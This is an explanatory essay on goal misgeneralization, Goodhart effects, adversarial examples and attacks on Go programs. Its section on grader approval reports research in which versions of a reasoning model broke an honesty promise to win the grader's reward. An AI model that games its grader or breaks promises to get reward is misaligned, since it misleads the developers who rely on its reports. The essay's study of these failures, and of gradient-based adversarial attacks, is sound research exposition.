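In one experiment, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and made the region larger step by step. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was by then an unreliable guide in training. So the failure can occur even when the proxy doesn't exactly match the true goal during training.

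In the second maze experiment, the agent trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location was no longer a clue. It earned a reward for reaching the line. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 episodes, not counting those in which the only path to the gem went through the line. Nothing in training had indicated whether color or shape mattered. It isn't obvious that the agent made a mistake, and Langosco and colleagues call its behavior goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines.

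In the third environment, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though they needed only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

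Unlike the corner and the color, the keys were necessary for getting the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such proxies because they are easier to learn than the intended goal, either by depending on simpler features or by coming up more often. An agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, so collecting keys gives it more frequent signs of progress.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek looked more closely at the yellow gem. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and concluded that the agents found their target through one color channel of the image. Repeating the training with only the random seed changed could produce an agent that behaved differently. Observing one agent may therefore reveal little about what the same procedure would produce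 the next time.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended this work to agents that learn one or more tasks in sequence. They compared over 100 training sequences in over 250 new environments, and they also pointed to the salience of features as an influence on how agents behave in those environments.

The term "goal misgeneralization" came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) collected further examples. In one, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in a wrong order, the agent still followed it.

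### What CoinRun isolates

The reward in CoinRun was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and the game rewarded it only for doing so, wherever the coin was. The CoinRun agent earned a low score by the programmers' own measure, unlike the program that exploited a video-game glitch.

Nobody searched for levels that would defeat the agent either. A program generated the test levels and put each coin in a random accessible place, regardless of how the agent would behave. Langosco and colleagues did choose the kind of change, because they knew that the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when such a change occurs, but not how often one occurs in ordinary use. In the tank parable, by contrast, nobody planned the change.

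Another test bears on whether the agent was optimizing a flawed score. The training method uses two networks. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come from the current screen, and the *actor* chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic is the part of the system closest to a reward model. The researchers tested it on 950 images from various points in the levels. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

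They then replaced the solid wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An agent trying to maximize its critic's score would have stopped there or turned back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running to the right. So the critic and the actor had learned different things, and neither had learned "get the coin." Because the agent was not searching for situations that its critic overrated, CoinRun is a fairly clean case of distribution shift without optimization pressure on a learned score.

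### A goal or a habit?

The behavior at the wall also supports an objection to the word "goal." An agent that keeps running after it passes the place where it always found the coin may only have a habit of moving right. If so, CoinRun would be an example of a skill applied at the wrong time, and it would be an exaggeration to say that the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from behavior, and they acknowledge that other goals might fit the same behavior. They also offer a definition meant to separate goals from habits. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: that it comes from something pursuing one of many possible goals, or that it comes from a *device*, a fixed rule that responds to what is in front of it. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable under the goal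 explanation than under the device explanation.

The definition was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. One walker always took the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another walker moved at random until it crossed a route it had memorized, then followed that route. For this walker, the probability was about 0.07.

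These results are reassuring about the definition, but the researchers already knew which of the scripted walkers were heading for a goal. They did not run the calculation on the CoinRun agents, so we still don't know whether those agents had a goal in this sense. They note that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

The other environments answer the objection better. A habit of moving in one direction would not take an agent to a yellow gem whose location changes from maze to maze, and collecting scattered keys also requires responding to where they are. Even if one calls this a complicated habit, a habit that gets the agent to the same kind of object from many starting points, by many routes, predicts much the same behavior as a goal does.

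Running past the coin is a divergence from the intended concept whether the agent has a goal or only a habit of moving right. The difference matters more for what the agent would do next. A habit of moving right is harmless in a setting where moving right achieves nothing, while an agent with a goal might find ways to reach it that never came up in training. Langosco and colleagues state that their results do not show an agent carrying out an optimization process of its own.

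### Choosing the training levels by search

Adding a few training levels with randomly placed coins worked well because the researchers knew which goals the agent might confuse. Developers of a more complicated system may not know this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore proposes searching for informative training levels without first identifying the proxy goal.

The search uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. A mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't. Standard training averages over a fixed mix of levels, so a regret of 1 on one level in a hundred adds only 0.01 to the average. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. The adversary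 would give the corner mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the mouse's regret would be 1 and it would no longer be within 0.02 of the best policy.

The paper proves that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof assumes that the deployment levels are among those the adversary can choose, and that the reward is correct in all of them.

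The researchers built three grid-world games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of the keys and chests game. They varied α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels, which a program generated without regard to how the agents would perform.

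With standard training, the agents in the corner game and the keys game pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up around 10 percent of the training levels. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough. The necessary share clearly depends on the game, so the 2 percent from CoinRun is not a general threshold, and a few counterexamples in the training data do not guarantee that an agent will learn from them.

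The researchers compared this with two search methods. One stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them again. The other, called ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels to produce similar ones. Both methods usually picked distinguishing levels much more often than random selection would have. In the corner game, all the search-based methods led to the intended behavior when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did with even fewer.

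The failure was often partial. The researchers tested individual mice from the corner game in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point, but with the cheese in a different place each time. With a larger share of distinguishing levels, or a more advanced search, the mouse could find the cheese in more places. An agent may therefore seem to have the right goal in one part of a maze and the wrong goal in another.

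How well the search worked depended on how well it could estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. In one version, a program solved each level exactly. ACCEL with this estimate avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. Few real tasks have such a solver, so the other version used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. In the keys game, the agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so its highest past return was a poor estimate of the best possible return, and ACCEL did worse than standard training.

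The search must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could not find any when α was zero. In a separate experiment, edits could move the cheese away from the corner, and ACCEL then prevented the failure even though the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

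These results show that a search can prevent a failure that would otherwise occur on unselected inputs. The search looked for levels where the agent did badly under a correct reward, which is very different from looking for inputs that a flawed reward model overrates. If the reward is wrong in the unusual levels the search finds, more training on them could reinforce the wrong behavior. The paper acknowledges this problem and leaves it to future work.

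### When the proxy is the grader's approval

An equivalent of the movable coin is much harder to find for large language models. Developers now train these models with RL on tasks such as programming, where an automatic *grader* scores each answer. A model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards what people want.

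In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single training run, which was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training. They changed what the models believed about the grader by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the grader and other authorities preferred but not how any AI behaved, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

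An early version of the method failed because the researchers told models about only one authority at a time, and the models drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain programming style, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. In the final version, the researchers therefore used documents that described two authorities with opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behavior between the copies shows which authority has more influence.

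They tested the method on three models that they had deliberately trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please.

In one experiment, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers completing the task. For a model from late in the o3 run, the first copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. If the model had followed the leadership's preferences, the second copy would have broken its promise more often. For a model from earlier in the run,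 the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

Both copies of the early model broke the promise much less often than the model had before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The comparison between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion, using harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the o3 models increasingly followed the grader when its preferences conflicted with another authority's. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later models were simply more responsive to anything they had read.

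As in CoinRun, the researchers separated two targets that had coincided in training, and they did not search for prompts that would bring out the worst behavior. But here the proxy is the source of the reward, so the usual remedy of varying the training tasks may not work. Moving the coin during training helped because an agent that ran to the end of the level lost reward. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full reward on every training task, however varied the tasks are. When the grader makes a mistake, that model gets more reward than one that does what the developers intended.

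In the minimax-regret paper's terms, a search that calculates regret from the grader's scores will find none in a model that always satisfies the grader. Developers would need another source of information about what they intended, one that the model could not treat as a second grader.

The o3 result may not hold for RL in general. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked rewards. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and the models they studied had not been through the safety training that released models normally receive.

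### Which traits spread in training

The two results would be easier to reconcile if researchers could predict which traits a given training run will favor. One approach borrows the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. In a simple model of language-model training, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) writes it as

T(t+1) − T(t) = Cov(ω, s).

T is the average level of a trait across the model's answers, s is its level in a particular answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of an agent's attempts have the trait, and a training step multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The covariance of s and ω is then 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of attempts with the trait rises from 50 to 55 percent.

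This can happen whenever the trait is more common among the answers that training reinforces, even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. In the paper's simulations, the rewards change over training in exactly the same way across settings while the trait develops differently, so a developer watching only the reward would see no difference between the runs. Similarly, moving right and getting the coin went together during training in CoinRun, and the reward reinforced both.

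Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on a range of models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied tasks will favor strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward.

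To see roughly why, suppose developers can run 10,000 training episodes. If they use ten games, each game gets 1,000 episodes, which may be enough for the agent to learn a separate habit for each. If they use 10,000 games, each gets one episode, and habits that work in only one game have little chance to develop. In either case, a strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it can earn a reward in all 10,000 episodes. Similarly, in an earlier toy model described in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very improbable, provided the training is varied enough.

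Whether more variety helps depends on whether the reward in the added cases penalizes the proxy. It helped in CoinRun because the random coins created levels in which running to the end no longer earned the reward. Adding thousands of new games in which the grader's approval is still rewarded would not discourage a model from seeking that approval, and according to the framework it would make things worse.

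Adding cases that resemble a known failure has limits too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented with ways of training older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to behave better. Training on cases like those in one of their tests improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have underestimated the problem. Training that looked less like the test worked better. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the difficult choices in training had been other people's to make.

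## Failure on inputs found by search

Choosing inputs for their high scores also selects for mistakes that raise the score. This happens even when the scores are right on average and every input is of a familiar kind.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the effect from choosing among projects, and Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are each worth 0, and an analyst estimates each value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect its value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate. With thirty such options, the expected shortfall is about 2.

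The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then tends to belong to the best option. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart, with the analyst picking the best option 73 percent of the time. When the values are 3 apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

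A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the "curse" is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. With three equally reliable estimates, taking the highest is still the analyst's best choice. This no longer holds if some estimates are much less reliable than others. In an example from Arbital's article on Goodhart's Curse, five options are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

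The highest estimate among the five good options is usually close to 12.3. For a bad option to beat that, its estimate must be at least 32.3 too high, which is only about a third of its standard deviation. This happens with probability 0.373, so

P(at least one bad option beats 12.3) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.373)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

An analyst who takes the highest estimate will therefore choose a bad option about 90 percent of the time, even though all ten estimates are unbiased. The chosen option is worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 for an option picked at random.

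Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates according to how unreliable they are. Suppose the analyst knows that options of this kind average −5, with a standard deviation of 15. Under the usual Bayesian formula, an estimate keeps 98 percent of its distance from that average if its error has a standard deviation of 2, but only 2 percent if its error has a standard deviation of 100. A bad option would then need an error of nearly eight standard deviations to win. But an analyst who wrongly believed that all ten estimates were equally reliable would discount them equally, so their order would stay the same and the bad options would win as often as before. Arbital makes the same point about AI, that a search over a very wide space would tend to find whatever flaws remain in the discounting.

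A classifier's score corresponds to the estimate. Its errors are fixed rather than random, since the same photograph always gets the same score, but someone who picks the highest-scoring photograph from a large pile is in much the same position as the analyst. Selection will often favor unfamiliar inputs, where scores tend to be least reliable, but it can go wrong without them, as the example of the three equal options shows.

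### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version, *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

*Regressional* Goodhart is close to the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure selects partly for noise. This affects every imperfect measure, even without novel inputs, but the effect is often mild. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that if the goal and the measure are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, the option with the highest measure is still the best choice for the goal. That option will be less good than one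 would expect from its measure.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes toward novel inputs with extreme values of the measure, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that was too simple. A straight line may fit the observed data well but be badly wrong further out, where the true relationship curves. The other cause is that the relationship itself changes at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A molecular smiley face would be a case of extremal Goodhart.

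In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who wants students to learn could raise their grades by altering the records. Each altered grade looks like any other, so the inputs need not be novel, but high grades become less likely to go with learning. The red make-up that raised a smile classifier's confidence also changed a sign of smiling without changing the smile itself.

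*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The agent can use any of the other three mechanisms, so whether the inputs are novel depends on which one it uses.

### Searching with gradients

Errors in a neural network can be found much faster than by going through a pile of photographs. In training, a *gradient* shows how a small change to each of the network's parameters would change its *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong answer. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, the same calculation works for pixels. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The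 result can be an adversarial example.

A simplified smile classifier shows how tiny changes to an image can change the result. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the brightness of 65,536 pixels, measured from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker brightens the pixels that have positive weights by 0.01 and darkens the others by 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 6.6. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of a smile, that can take the classifier from 5 percent confidence to 97 percent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03, so ordinary camera noise would not reveal the problem.

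Real networks are not linear, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. They also keep the total change within a set limit. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most common limit is a change of 8 to any color value, on a scale of 0 to 255. A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of test photographs it still labels correctly under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one ordinary network labels 94.78 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.

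### Errors on two spheres

It is hard to say whether an adversarial photograph is novel. It looks ordinary, but a camera would be very unlikely to produce exactly that pattern of changes, and nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs to check. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using artificial data with a known distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, "Adversarial Spheres."

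Each data point is a list of 500 numbers that gives its position in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, spread evenly over each, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. The network made no errors, so its true error rate is below about one in four million, with 99 percent confidence.

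They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and moving it in small steps in whichever direction raised the network's loss. After each step they pulled the point back onto its sphere, so the correct label never changed and every point they tried was one that the training distribution could have produced. The search still found errors, and the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

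This is probably the clearest case of search finding failures on inputs that are not novel. The spheres look the same from every direction, so a misclassified point is as likely to be drawn as any other point on its sphere. A filter based only on the training distribution could not single it out, because it is unusual only in how one particular trained network classifies it.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, and its errors are easier to understand. After a rotation of the axes, it calculates

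α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum is above 1. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. When the researchers trained it on a million points, well over half of the 500 values ended up outside that range. It still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere.

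A random point has a small component along every axis, so the values that are too high and too low average out. But if α₁ is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along the first axis has a sum of 1.2, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere. A search can find such a point by moving toward the first axis, while random sampling will almost never get close to one.

More data can help. With an unlimited supply of new points, the simpler network learned 500 correct values and had no errors left to find. But in another run, a network that started with correct values acquired errors within 1,000 steps of further training. Training reduced the average loss, which very rare points hardly affect.

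The researchers also proved that errors on the inner sphere cannot be far from typical points. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1 percent, the distance is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Dimension matters a great deal here, and when the researchers repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors.

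The shape of the data does not force a classifier of handwritten digits to have errors as close to the images as it does. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST digit collection that had an error rate of 0.7 percent, and the nearest error was 1.3 away from an image on average. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the images and was about 6.6 away on average. Even on the spheres, part of the difficulty comes from the learning method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method, which links nearby points. With a modest amount of training data, it separates the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack.

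### Fragile features or leftover errors?

The spheres suggest that adversarial examples are errors that remain because the input space is too large for training to remove them all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well, even though people don't recognize them and small changes to the image can reverse them. A network learns these *non-robust features* because they help it predict the label.

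*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which a network is trained only on adversarial examples. In a simplified version, an attacker alters photographs of birds until a first network labels them "bicycle", and alters photographs of bicycles until it labels them "bird". A second network is then trained on the altered photographs with those labels. Every label looks wrong to a person, yet the second network does well on unaltered photographs of birds and bicycles. It must have learned from the patterns the attacker added, so the patterns that made the first network label a bird "bicycle" must also occur in real photographs of bicycles, and likewise for birds.

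This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, and often into giving the same wrong label. Networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same patterns. If each network just had its own leftover errors, those errors would be less likely to coincide.

The two explanations imply different effects of more training data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the classifier is like the mouse that learned to go to the corner, and more photographs of the same kind would only confirm what it learned. If the failures are instead leftover errors like those found on the spheres, more data should make them rarer.

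Both causes may well operate at once. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of network weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with features that people recognize. For example, a network might respond to a small detail that usually accompanies a bird's wing. If an attacker adds the detail without the wing, the picture looks senseless to people, even though the network learned the detail from real wings.

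Salvatore and colleagues studied the geometry of this failure for real images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned more than 90 percent confidence to a given class, such as "cat". They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network classified as one class varied in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that class, and they generally looked like noise. If the region of images classified as "cat" fills nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog must be close to it.

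In the same measurement on 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted images in fewer dimensions, but even the most robust accepted them in about 250. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove which is the cause. The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because it includes everything a network would accept but only the photographs that people happened to take, and people would accept many other pictures as cats.

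### What robust training changes

The standard defense is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* attributes the usual formulation to Aleksander Madry and colleagues:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum taken over changes δ no larger than ε.

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is a photograph, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The inner step searches for the change δ within the limit that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the right label despite that change. This generally requires a larger network than ordinary training, because the network has to give the right label under every allowed change to each photograph.

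When Madry and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained this way, the easiest way to change its answer was to change the digit itself rather than add a faint haze. The search removed part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7.

Gaziv and colleagues, whose experiments Davis cited, found something similar with photographs of animals. They measured changes by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. On that scale, typical photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, are about 130 apart. They trained networks to withstand changes of up to 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would make the networks label the animal as a different one. When people saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, their answers shifted too. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people, so the search had found particular directions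 of change that affected both the networks and the people.

Even without robust training, image models and people respond to some of the same changes. The talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) described an experiment in which people saw two slightly altered pictures, neither of which showed a cat, and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat. Changes that made image models classify a picture as a cat biased people's choices by 2 to 3 percent at the smallest size of change discussed in the talk. This effect is real but very small compared with the effect of the same kind of change on an ordinary network.

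Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found much less agreement between classifiers and people on pictures that were not small alterations of photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labeled differently by two of four robustly trained ImageNet classifiers. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". The search used no gradients, but repeatedly varied the generator's input and moved toward the variants on which the two classifiers disagreed most confidently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the others who saw the picture about 86 percent of the time, but each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time.

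That result is partly due to the design. Each picture was made so that two of the classifiers would label it differently, and a person's answer could match only one of them, so the average for the four had to be 50 percent. But a classifier with humanlike categories would have done clearly better than the rest, and none of the four did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, allow a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Classifiers that were more robust did not agree with people noticeably more often.

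These results are compatible with Gaziv's. Robust training controls what a network does near real photographs, and Gaziv's team started from photographs, while the generator could produce pictures far from any of them. But these results make Gaziv's experiment weaker evidence that robust networks and people draw the same boundaries in general, which bears on the 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano about "squiggles."

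Even robustness to small changes is far from solved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. The most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 labels 75.28 percent of attacked photographs correctly. The protection also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the same model gets 93.6 percent right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4 steps of color instead of 8, the best of Reznik's four classifiers scored 62.3 percent under attack and 79.7 percent without one.

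*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people give attacked CIFAR-10 pictures their original labels only about 90 percent of the time, because roughly one picture in ten no longer fits its label. A perfect score may therefore be the wrong standard. The best model would still be about 15 points short of people. Christiano's guess that enough capacity and data would make networks robust could still be right in principle, but the paper estimated that closing this gap by scaling up the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips.

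### Superhuman Go programs

A search can also find errors in systems that never depended on human labels. In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so the intended concept of a winning position is unambiguous. A program can play against itself to generate as many training games as its developers' budget allows.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. It won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing well. Amateurs can easily beat it, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes.

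The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not specific to one network's weights. Human experts could also learn the strategy and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. The failure probably involved novelty as well as search, since self-play would seldom have produced such positions when two strong players would have little reason to steer a game into them.

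The attack was hard to defend against. Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against it. Later attempts included further training on *cyclic groups*, closed loops of stones that KataGo tended to misjudge, and a new network design with a *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites both attempts, including a post that described KataGo as "partially resistant" to cyclic groups after the extra training. At the end of 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still used KataGo as an example of a leading program vulnerable to this kind of attack.

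A defended program may withstand the old adversary and still fail against a new one. To test for this, researchers have to run a new search against the defended program. If that search finds no failures, it may have been too weak.

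## Whether optimization is only a strong form of distribution shift

When a search picks the inputs that a classifier scores highest, their distribution differs from that of the training data. In that sense every search causes a distribution shift, even if each input it picks is ordinary, like the points on the two spheres. Optimization pressure might then be just a large shift, and one measure of shift size would cover both.

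### Measuring both on one scale

A simple measure is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in training and Q(x) its probability in use, and suppose that Q(x) ≤ w · P(x) for every x. Adding this up over all the inputs that the system misjudges gives

error rate in use = Σ Q(x) ≤ w · Σ P(x) = w × error rate on the training distribution.

If w is 10, an error rate of 0.1 percent can rise to at most 1 percent. The proof doesn't depend on why some inputs became more common, so it applies whether the cause was a search or an accident.

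The result is an upper bound on how much the failure rate can rise, and a distribution shift can reach that bound without any search. The mouse that always goes to the corner fails in 1 percent of its training mazes and 90 percent of its deployment mazes. If every maze with the cheese elsewhere became 90 times as common, w is 90, and the 90-fold rise in the failure rate equals the bound.

The simplest search to analyze is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n inputs from the training distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. An input x can be kept only if at least one of the n draws is x, which has probability at most n · P(x), so w is at most n.

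Researchers more often measure a shift by its *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the inputs that the system meets in use. For best-of-n sampling, let u be the share of the training distribution that scores below a given input. A random input is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The winner's u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The ratio Q/P is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and log u averages −1/n for the winner, so

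KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this widely used formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a system has only two equally likely outputs, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same input twice, as with photographs.

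### An error rate of one in a million

Suppose a smile classifier wrongly accepts one input in a million and scores these inputs above every real smile. The highest-scoring of n samples is wrong whenever the samples include such an input, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| How the input arises | Largest possible w | KL divergence | Chance of a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 percent |
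| An unselected tenfold shift | 10 | at most 2.3 | at most 0.001 percent |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.001 percent |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1 percent |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63 percent |
| Best of 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 15.1 | over 99.99 percent |

Going from a thousand draws to a million roughly doubles the KL divergence but raises the error rate more than 600-fold. A developer who tracked only the KL divergence might not realize how much the error rate had risen.

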